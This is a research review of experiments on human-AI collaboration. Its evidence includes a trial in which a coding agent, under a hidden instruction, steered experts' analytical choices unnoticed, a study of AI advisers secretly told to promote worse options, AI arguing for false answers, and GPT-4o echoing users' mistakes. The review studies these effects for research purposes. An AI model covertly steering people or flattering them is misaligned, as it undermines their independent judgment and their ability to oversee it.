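The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance, and two of them suggest why this might help. In one, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the second, an AI estimated which images it would classify better than a person, classified those and left the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared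 with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were better than the AI's drafts but worse than the summaries people wrote from scratch.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar division in fact-checking, where the AI's confidence determined which claims went to human raters. This division reached 90.3% accuracy, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone. Giving the raters AI assistance, however, stopped helping once practice had raised their unassisted accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%.

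Dividing the work also changes who controls it. The therapists influenced the assessment but didn't make it. In the image experiment, the AI chose which images people would judge, so people had no say over the others. Both arrangements improved accuracy by dropping the usual rule that a person makes the final decision in every case.

### How AI agents did the reviewing

AI agents did most of the work in the 2026 review. Vaccaro and colleagues registered a protocol in advance and built the agents to carry it out, so that the analysis can update automatically as new papers appear. The agents started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then added 15,495 more by following citations backwards and forwards from every paper they included. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, on GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts,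 accepted 420 and extracted the scores, standard deviations and sample sizes.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check. They also had an agent from a different model family, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check its own random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements arose because it couldn't get the full text. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

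That last result is encouraging because AI has had the most trouble with extraction. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools have omitted outcomes and invented numbers at this step. But even if a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, nearly one in ten of all the papers could still have them. Missing studies are even harder to check for. If the screening agent had wrongly rejected 1% of the roughly 13,000 records it discarded, the analysis would lack about 130 eligible papers, and a sample of 30 discarded records would probably contain none of them.

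Missing papers would bias the averages only if their results differed from those of the papers included. The similarity to the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, makes a large error less likely. It is weaker evidence for the moderator results, which depend on how the agents classified each experiment.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can't know when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this lack of feedback explains much of the pessimistic result from 2024. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, and they supplied 98 of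 the 370 effects.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Across all conditions, the evidence that feedback matters was weak, raising the odds by a factor of only 2.4. The average effect (g, measured against the better of the person or the AI alone) was not clearly different from zero with or without feedback. In conditions with explanations, the evidence raised the odds by a factor of 21. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. Otherwise, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

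This reading is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. Only 24 effects came from experiments that combined explanations with feedback, and the credible interval for their average ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the moderators from the 2024 analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. They still call their findings correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

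*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer.

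When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no reliable difference. So people learned from feedback whether to trust the AI, though the study didn't test whether this leads to synergy. The AI also tried to persuade people of its assigned answer even when that answer was false, which an office assistant is not supposed to do.

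Many office decisions are closer to the version without feedback. A procurement manager may learn after a year that the chosen supplier delivers late, but never learns how the rejected one would have done. In such work the poor average results may be realistic, even if people could do better with better feedback. Berger and colleagues also found that all 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings, so none of them covers what happens after months of working with the same system.

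### What a score can show about control

A score measures how well people and AI did together, but not whose judgment prevailed. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. One analyst copies all its answers, and another, who is right 80% of the time alone, ignores it. Both analysts score 80% and have a g of zero against the better partner, though the AI determined all of the first analyst's answers and none of the second's.

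Telling them apart requires a record of what the person would have chosen without the AI, which most of the experiments didn't keep for each decision. Berger and colleagues counted only 114 of the 370 effects in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 236 in which they saw the AI's output while deciding.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and a much weaker Llama model 39%. People's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 points with Llama. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, contrary to the average result in the pooled experiments.

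Copying can't explain all of this, because people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. They may have supplied a missing step, spotted an error or asked in a way that drew out a better answer. It's hard to say whose judgment produced these results, but the person did more than approve them. Still, people's own skill at answering questions counted for about half as much as when they worked alone. Much of the rest depended on how well they worked with the AI, and the people who were best at this weren't always the best solo performers.

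Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with AI had also done better on average than either alone. But the gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. The experiment came from one of the ten papers with feedback in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis. So even with feedback, a study can show good synergy while people give up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

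The pooled results are better evidence of how formal authority affects accuracy. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where the AI was the stronger partner, this arrangement was less accurate on average than the AI alone, because people overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the same with 95 people who judged tutors' replies to students with help from GPT-4. They did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4 alone. Experienced tutors often overrode its correct suggestions, while people with no tutoring experience followed its advice more consistently and gained more from it. The experienced tutors exercised more control, in that their own judgment decided the outcome more often, but this made them less accurate.

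Vaccaro and colleagues point out that an employer might accept that drawback if the person prevents rare but very expensive mistakes. Where the law requires a person to decide, the gain over humans alone is the more useful figure because using the AI alone isn't an option.

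## Experiments on judgment calls: whose preference settles the choice

Most of the pooled experiments gave people questions with right answers. They leave out judgment calls, such as how to evaluate a programme when two competent analysts could defend different conclusions.

Analysts' own beliefs affect these choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites work by Borjas and Breznau on a study in which many research teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed, because those beliefs influenced technical choices such as which countries and survey years to include.

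Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial to find out whose preferences guide judgment calls when an expert works with an AI agent. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, and Herdağdelen took part in its fellows programme. According to the company's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to check the assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

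### The farm programme trial

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board had set a threshold of about a 3–4% increase in productivity. Participants received farm data and had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

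On the way they faced five decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), by the data scientist Stephen Turner, reproduces a diagram from Anthropic that lists the options. The arguments in the table are typical of those an analyst could give for each option.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, which shows whether the land produces more | Yield relative to operating cost, because a farm that grows more only by spending more isn't more efficient |
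| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, which compares productivity in the two groups and corrects for measured differences such as farm size | Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership, because the board is deciding about all farms | Enrolled farms, because the data show the service's effect on them most directly |
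| How to weight farms | Per farm, so that every member counts equally | By production, so that the result reflects the cooperative's total output |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

The choice of comparison method matters because farms joined voluntarily, and those that joined may already have been better run. Levels adjustment deals with this if the analyst has measured every important difference between the groups. Difference-in-differences can handle unmeasured differences that stay constant, but only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the service. An analyst usually can't prove from the data that either method's condition holds.

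Any of the first four decisions could change the recommendation. Suppose that small farms make up 80% of the members but grow only 30% of the crop, and that the service raises productivity by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones. The average gain can be correctly calculated in two ways. Counting every farm equally gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5%, which is above the board's threshold. Weighting farms by production gives 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5%, which is below it.

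For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden instruction told it to argue for that option. The German AI news site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, and none guessed.

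### How far the choices followed the coin

As in the earlier supplier example, the effect of the agent's lean is p − q, where p is the probability that a participant chooses option A when the agent leans towards A, and q is the same probability when the agent leans towards B.

Averaged over the four analytical decisions, the effect was 0.72, or 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). Reports of the trial usually give a different figure, that participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. The two figures express the same result. When the agent leans towards A, participants agree with it with probability p, and when it leans towards B, they agree with probability 1 − q. A fair coin makes the two leans equally common, so the overall rate of agreement is

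½p + ½(1 − q) = (1 + p − q)/2 = (1 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86.

The 72-point effect is a better measure of control than the 86% agreement rate, because participants who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, then in 72% of decisions the participant would have chosen the other option had the coin landed the other way. In the remaining 28%, the participant would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent favoured that choice in half of them, or 14% of all decisions. Adding this 14% to the 72% gives the 86% agreement rate. If some participants did oppose the agent on purpose, others must have followed it in more than 72% of decisions to produce the same average.

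The agent often had no opposing view to overcome. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect in which the first number or proposal mentioned pulls later judgments towards it.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other one, they switched 60% of the time. This was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. The 60% rate is striking because people who commit early probably hold firmer views than average. However, it probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most. The 50 participants made at most 200 analytical decisions and spoke first in no more than about 46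 of them, and the coin would have had the agent oppose them in about half of those.

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted the choice between rolling out and discontinuing by 17 points, which corresponds to about 58% agreement with the agent (p = 0.069). Participants were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent leaned that way (p = 0.110). Neither result was statistically significant, and both rest on far fewer choices than the 72-point effect because each person made only one recommendation.

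The experts may have had less control over the decision that mattered most than it appears. By the time they reached it, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, and the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each participant's recommendation from the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions alone. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing the more common recommendation for everyone. The researchers label this analysis exploratory, so it needs confirming with new participants, but it fits the earlier point that controlling only the last stage of a decision may give a person little say in the result.

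### What participants said about their decisions

Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Participants who always chose the option the agent leaned toward were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

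Participants' sense of ownership was therefore a poor guide to whose preference had decided the analysis. But the ownership question was about the recommendation, and the agent's lean had affected that choice only weakly when they came to make it. They had compared the estimate with the threshold and reached a conclusion, so it would be too strong to call half the participants deluded. They seem not to have considered how they had arrived at the estimate.

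The 15% figure also has an innocent explanation. People who have to explain why yield per hectare was the right measure will normally give a reason without saying where it came from, just as an economist defending a method wouldn't usually name the colleague who first suggested it. Some participants might also have thought of the same arguments unaided, since there are a limited number of reasons to prefer one standard method over another, but coincidence can't easily explain answers that matched the agent's wording.

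Either way, a manager who reads the analyst's justification will find a competent argument and usually no sign that an AI supplied it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. The trial could measure that influence only because the researchers knew the result of each coin flip.

### Persuasion or deferral

An obvious objection is that the 72 points measure persuasion, and that calling it deferral is unfair. The agent gave participants an honest argument for a defensible option, and they did nothing wrong by accepting it. People often change their minds for good reasons, and an expert who never did so would be a worse expert.

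The random assignment counts somewhat against this. Participants mostly chose the option their agent favoured, whether that was weighting by production or counting farms equally. Both groups had the same data and the same question, so if they had all considered the best case for each option, the assignment should have made little difference. Most of the participants who were persuaded had therefore heard only one side, and they often didn't ask for the other. KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might disagree.

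Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. A further experiment could help separate the two by having some agents state a preference without reasons. If people followed the unexplained preference as often as the argued one, the arguments would be having little effect. Another group could hear the best case for each option from an agent with no preference, which would show what experts choose when they have heard both sides.

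People also follow arguments that ought not to persuade them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options in a financial or emotional decision, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one, and these raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people still called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful, and 79% said the same of one that also used known influence tactics. Because some options were better than others, the experiment measured overreliance, which the farm trial couldn't. Still, its results make it harder to infer that people who agree with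 an honest agent have weighed its case carefully.

The participants' lack of familiarity with the subject may matter more than the quality of the arguments. They knew the methods but were new to farming, the data were synthetic, and no real cooperative would suffer from a bad recommendation. Almost a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Someone who has worked with farms for twenty years might have a firm view on yield per hectare and keep it. According to 凤凰网, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 participants, the trial could have detected only large differences between groups. Evidence about people doing work they know well, such as consultants who challenged an AI's answers, has to come from field studies.

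The main effect, 72 points, is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with 50 people. The small sample does limit what can be concluded from the trial about the final recommendation.

KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a good result, and it protects less well if some results already exist. Again the 72-point effect is fairly safe, because comparing choices under the two leans is the natural way to analyse a coin flip and leaves little room for adjustment. The switching result is less safe, because it depends on how the researchers defined when a participant had "taken a side".

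Anthropic was studying its own product. The direction of the main result doesn't look self-serving, because a company that sells agents to professionals has no clear interest in showing that professionals let the agent make their choices for them. It would still be good for an independent group to repeat the experiment, including with other companies' agents, especially as the trial tested only one task.

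### Agents that nobody told to take a side

Ordinary agents have preferences even without the trial's hidden instruction to favour yield per hectare. When Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no preference to follow, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents analysed identical numbers under different descriptions of the topic. In all three subject areas, the agents reached affirmative conclusions most often when the description fitted their prior beliefs and least often when it went against them.

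Telling an agent to hold a general opinion doesn't always change its analysis. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, two coding agents told to hold an anti-immigration belief produced almost the same average estimates as they did without that instruction. The farm trial gave the agent a specific position on each decision, which is a much more direct way to make it favor one option.

In the trial, the coin sent participants in different directions, so their choices still varied. If every analyst instead uses an agent with the same preferences, their choices will become more alike. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. Two of them would then agree on any one decision half the time, and on all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If both used an agent with the same default and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any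 one decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about 33% of the time. These figures assume that the decisions are independent and that the agent's influence is equally strong on each.

Someone comparing the two reports could mistake this agreement for confirmation. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that such a false consensus can affect the independence of AI safety reviews, where the experts may be using the model they are supposed to assess. The researchers suggest agents that argue both sides or ask for the user's view first.

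### Faster work with fewer errors

The agent improved both speed and accuracy. 凤凰网 reports that analyses took a median of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent, and that the share with serious flaws in method or code was 55% without AI and 6% with the agent.

The comparison with people who worked without AI was not randomised. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, and all 50 participants in the trial had an agent. The people without AI may have differed from them in skill, motivation or how the researchers recruited them, and any of these could account for part of the gap. The figures also favour Anthropic's product, so they deserve more caution than the result about deferral. Some benefit is still likely, because pooled experiments show that people generally do better with AI than without it, and current agents write statistical code well.

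If the benefit is real, it makes the loss of control harder to see. An employer who introduced such an agent would get reports sooner, with fewer mistakes, from analysts who felt that the recommendations were their own. Checking the code would not reveal that the agent had in effect chosen what to measure and how to weight it. The employer might reasonably accept this, since the analysts' own preferences might not match the company's either, but it would be wrong to describe the recommendations as the analysts' independent judgment.

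### When delegation leaves people unable to explain the work

In the farm trial, experts could usually give a good reason for their choices. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied people with a wider range of skill and found that many could not explain the work they had produced. Twenty professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering, described their thoughts aloud as they worked with a coding agent. Each had 30 minutes for a data science task that the company had used in hiring.

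The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in, such as treating a sharp fall in meetings and emails as a sign of leaving. Choosing the stand-in is a judgment call, but it is clearly wrong to give the model the same data that defines it. If the analyst defines "leaving" by a fall in meetings and then includes the number of meetings as an input, the model can simply reproduce the definition. It will appear to be more than 90% accurate while revealing nothing about who leaves. Statisticians call this error label leakage, and the agent made it by default.

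Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four were classed as experts based on their self-rated data science experience and skill. Good accuracy scores hid the error in notebooks that looked finished.

The researchers rated how much each person had left to the agent. People who stayed more involved finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1) but understood more of what they had made (0.73). One senior designer sent only two prompts, first pasting in the instructions and asking for a plan, then asking whether the result met the requirements. The designer's notebook was complete, but the designer scored zero on understanding it. An expert data scientist who explored the data step by step got full marks for understanding but completed only an eighth of the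 task.

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker than for the trade-off between finishing and understanding. Participants who pasted the brief into the agent averaged 51% on validity, compared with 65% for those who explored the data and broke the problem down. Validity was 62% for people with high understanding and 51% for those with low understanding, but this difference was not statistically significant. The scoring may also have favoured unfinished work. A participant who never trained a model couldn't commit label leakage, so the researchers left that item out of the participant's score. People who delegated more were scored on this item, the hardest one, more often, partly because they had finished more.

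Expertise helped only when people used it. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a data scientist, delegated the work to three subagents (helper agents directed by the main one) and ran out of time before reviewing the output. Experts more often made the methodological choices themselves, while novices tended to approve the agent's choices. Novices who want to stay in charge may not be able to. One designer, who distrusted the agent more than any other participant did, reported being unable to identify problems in its output and having to rely on it anyway.

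As in the farm trial, participants' reports about themselves poorly predicted what the researchers observed. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output, but the researchers did not rate their notebooks as more complete or more valid. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the session than they had said beforehand they usually are when working with AI, and none was more involved. The task was unfamiliar to many of them, though, so they may have described their usual work accurately.

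The expert data scientist who had understood everything gave a reason why starting with the agent's version might narrow a person's thinking: "I am more involved in what the AI has produced now" than in the original thought. The anchoring explanation of the farm trial would predict something similar.

Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, and the study can't support more than that, because its 20 participants came from one company and were not randomly assigned to delegate. They also had only 30 minutes for a task that job applicants had been given several days to complete. With more time, the careful participants might have finished, and the fast ones might have checked their work.

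### When the user's view shapes the AI's advice

In the farm trial, the coin guaranteed that the agent's preference didn't come from the participant. Ordinary users often tell an AI what they think before asking for its opinion, and the AI may repeat their view. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the results with experts' rankings, so the tasks had an accepted answer, which real judgment calls lack.

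People who began with worse rankings received worse advice from GPT-4o. Initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more such items in GPT-4o's recommendation. When GPT-4o repeated a larger share of a user's mistakes, the user's final ranking was less accurate.

When an assistant repeats a user's own view, the user can easily mistake it for a second opinion. The farm trial's agent had instructions to keep its position unless the data clearly contradicted it, so an everyday assistant might defer more readily to a user who had already stated a view.

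The evidence suggests an echo but doesn't prove it. The initial rankings were not randomly assigned, and GPT-4o never ranked the items without first receiving input from a user. People and language models may be prone to misranking some of the same items, in which case both rankings would contain the same errors even if neither had influenced the other.

Koyuturk and colleagues also tested whether training helps. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. One group of 28 then received general advice on writing clear prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. GPT-4o still repeated the second group's mistakes about as often as the first group's, but it became less likely to put a user's wrong item at exactly the same place in the ranking. The odds of this were about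 a quarter of what they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). The specialised training did not measurably improve the accuracy of people's final rankings.

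## Experiments on generating and selecting ideas

The analysts in the farm trial chose between two options that already existed. Idea work starts earlier, with framing the problem, and continues through producing ideas, developing them and choosing among them. An AI can lead one of these steps and have no part in the next. A manager who picks the winning idea may have had no say in which ideas were on the list.

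Experiments show little about who would decide what is worth solving, which is the first step, because the researchers or a client usually set the problem. There is much more evidence about the other three steps.

### Asking questions or rewriting

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied who led the work on an idea. They asked 486 adults in the UK, recruited online, to find a new use for a car's existing features, such as its cameras, sensors or speakers, and randomly assigned them to five groups:

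- **Questions.** GPT-4.1 supplied facts about the features and analogies from other fields to prompt alternative ideas. The participant picked one, and the model asked questions to help develop it.
- **Suggestions.** The model proposed three alternative ideas and later three ways to elaborate the chosen one, but the participant did the refining.
- **Rewriting.** The participant typed an idea of at most ten words. The model turned it into a fuller and more original one, which the participant could edit.
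- **Ordinary chat.** The participant used the model freely, with no special instructions on either side.
- **No AI.**

In the first three groups, participants came up with a starting idea before the AI did anything. Four experts from the innovation department of a car manufacturer rated the final ideas for originality and usefulness, and participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the idea was their own. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculated

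diversity of an idea = 1 − cos(its embedding, the average embedding of the other ideas in its group).

An idea that closely resembles the rest of its group scores near 0.

| Group | Quality | Diversity | Felt ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
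| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Rewriting raised quality by 0.55 standard deviations over working without AI, and questions raised it by 0.36. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Suggestions and ordinary chat did not reliably change quality. Leaving the person in the lead was therefore not enough to improve quality reliably, since people also led in the suggestion group, where they mostly added details that the model had already proposed.

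Maier and colleagues conclude that questions preserve ownership, and people who answered questions did feel more ownership than people who used AI in other ways. But they still felt about 0.4 points less ownership than people who had no AI, and they reported as much effort as people working alone. Employers who want better ideas with less work would find rewriting more attractive, and tired employees might too.

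The researchers read 20 randomly chosen conversations from each AI group they examined. In the rewriting group, 18 of the 20 participants accepted the model's version without developing it further, although they had formal authority to change any of the text.

It is less clear that people led in the question group. One participant started with the idea of using a car's cameras for video calls. The model pointed out that the cameras work in low light and infrared, and the participant switched to using them to detect threats. The participant thought of the new use, but the model had chosen which fact to mention. A participant told about the wide viewing angle instead might have reached a different idea and felt just as much ownership of it. The experiment didn't vary the facts or questions, so it can't show how strongly they steered people.

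In a second experiment, 640 people had a more ordinary task than the car one, inventing a product for university students that would sell for less than £40. Students rated the results. Questions and rewriting again raised quality, this time by about half a standard deviation each, but suggestions again did not. People who answered questions also felt more ownership than those whose ideas the model rewrote, and their ideas were more diverse. But the students were no keener to buy the rewritten products (2.24 on the purchase scale) than those people had invented without AI (2.34). The products from the question group scored 2.51. The higher ratings for originality and usefulness may therefore be partly due to better-written descriptions.

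### Who has the first idea

Participants in the rewriting group had supplied the starting idea themselves. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) tested what happens when the AI supplies it instead. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. Students in the first group only approved or rejected what the AI produced at every stage, and were told not to offer ideas. Those in the second devised the idea and outline alone, then had the AI draft and edit. Those in the third worked with the AI throughout.

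The approvers' stories were the weakest. The change in their quality ratings from the first day to the second was 0.43 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the change for students who worked with the AI throughout (p = 0.007). The difference from students who had devised their own outlines was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Students who had written well on their own lost the most by only approving. All three groups took about equally long, so approving did not save time. One approver reported feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

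The quality result is now mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT 3.5 wrote much worse stories than current models do. When GPT-4.1 took the lead in Maier and colleagues' experiments, quality rose, but the tasks differed too, so the two studies don't show exactly when AI-led work became better. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to last longer, because they attribute them to people's wish to exercise judgment rather than to the AI's weaknesses. That seems plausible, though people may take less pride in naming a long list of products than in writing a story.

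A test with employees at the clothing company H&M had similar findings. Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, reports that those who began developing an idea before turning to generative AI felt more ownership of the result. This could matter because ideas in a large company need someone to argue for them. But the researchers measured how willing employees said they were to promote their ideas, not whether the company used them.

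AI can also improve the total output while reducing what people contribute. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 people brainstormed, and some could ask a language model for ideas whenever they wanted. Together, the person and the model produced more ideas, of more kinds, and did better on novelty and value than people working alone. The ideas that people with AI came up with themselves were no better than those of people without it, and there may have been fewer of them. Part of the advantage comes from adding the model's ideas to the person's. For example, someone who would have written 12 ideas alone might write 10 and copy 15 from the model, for a total of 25.

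"Smart loafing" is the paper's term for cutting back one's own effort when a capable AI can do the work. Doing so may be sensible, but participants with the model didn't report a lower mental load than those without it. Perhaps they spent the effort they saved on reading and judging the model's ideas.

In a laboratory experiment by Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian, asking an AI for ideas improved performance mainly because people then used more of the AI's wording. Once the researchers accounted for how much of the wording people used, asking for ideas had almost no effect. This suggests that the AI helped more by supplying text than by inspiring ideas. But people chose how much of the AI's text to use, so those who used a lot may have differed in other ways, such as how well they judged the text.

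People in that experiment performed best with roughly eight queries, and worse with far fewer or far more. Huang (2025), in *Unlocking creativity with artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern after assigning 139 business professionals and 319 other working adults to use ChatGPT to different degrees. Moderate use was associated with the most creative work. Managers can't take a target from either result, because the best amount of use presumably depends on the task and on how good the model is. Both studies also measured the quality of the work, not whose ideas it contained.

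### Better ideas that resemble one another

In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that writers with access to AI ideas produced better short stories, but that the stories were more similar to one another. This loss of variety matters to a company that collects ideas from many people in the hope that a few will be unusual.

Similarity among ideas is also indirect evidence of control. If a hundred employees with different tastes and experience submit ideas that resemble one another more than they otherwise would, something the employees share has probably shaped the ideas, and an AI with the same tendencies in every conversation is an obvious candidate. Because this measure works only for groups, it can't show whether the AI determined a particular person's idea.

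Later experiments suggest that the loss of variety depends heavily on whether the person or the AI leads. Hosanagar and Ahn compared each story with the average of its group, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity was 0.78 for students who only approved the AI's work, 0.74 for those who worked with the AI throughout and 0.71 for those who devised their own outlines. Stories written on the first day, without AI, averaged 0.65. Because everyone wrote without AI first, the gap between the two days could partly reflect practice or fatigue. The comparison among the three groups is more reliable because students were assigned to them at random.

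The approvers' stories drew on an average of 4.1 literary genres each, compared with 3.5 for stories written without AI, but they tended to combine the same genres. A single story could therefore look varied even though the collection as a whole had narrowed.

Maier and colleagues compared each person's idea before and after the AI took part. Ideas moved closer to the average starting idea when the AI rewrote them (by 0.09 on the study's diversity scale) and slightly closer when it made suggestions (0.03). They moved further away when it asked questions (0.07). So AI can make a set of ideas more diverse as well as less.

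Part of the measured similarity may come from wording. If the same model writes up every idea, the texts will share its phrases and style, which can make their embeddings similar even when the underlying ideas differ. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hosanagar and Ahn's genre results depend less on wording and also show the approvers converging.

More diverse ideas aren't always better, either. In both of Maier and colleagues' experiments, ordinary chat produced some of the most diverse ideas, without any gain in quality. The researchers suspect that some participants ignored the limits of the task. Ideas outside those limits would add diversity without being useful.

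The value of variety depends on how many ideas the company will use. Suppose it wants only the best of 20, and quality scores in the car experiment follow a bell curve. The best idea should then score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. Without AI, the average was 2.68 and the standard deviation 0.85, so the expected best score is 2.68 + 1.87 × 0.85 = 4.27. With rewriting, the average was 3.11 and the standard deviation 0.74, which gives 4.49. Rewriting improves the average idea by 0.43 points but the best one by only about half as much, because it also makes quality more uniform. The calculation treats the 20 ideas as independent. If several of the rewritten ideas are versions of the same idea, the company is choosing from fewer than 20, and the advantage of rewriting shrinks further.

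### Longer and closer collaboration

In these experiments, people mostly worked with the AI once. Human teams often improve with practice, and AI can do some of a teammate's work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that individuals with AI at Procter & Gamble matched teams without it. It would be reasonable to expect a person and an AI to improve with practice too.

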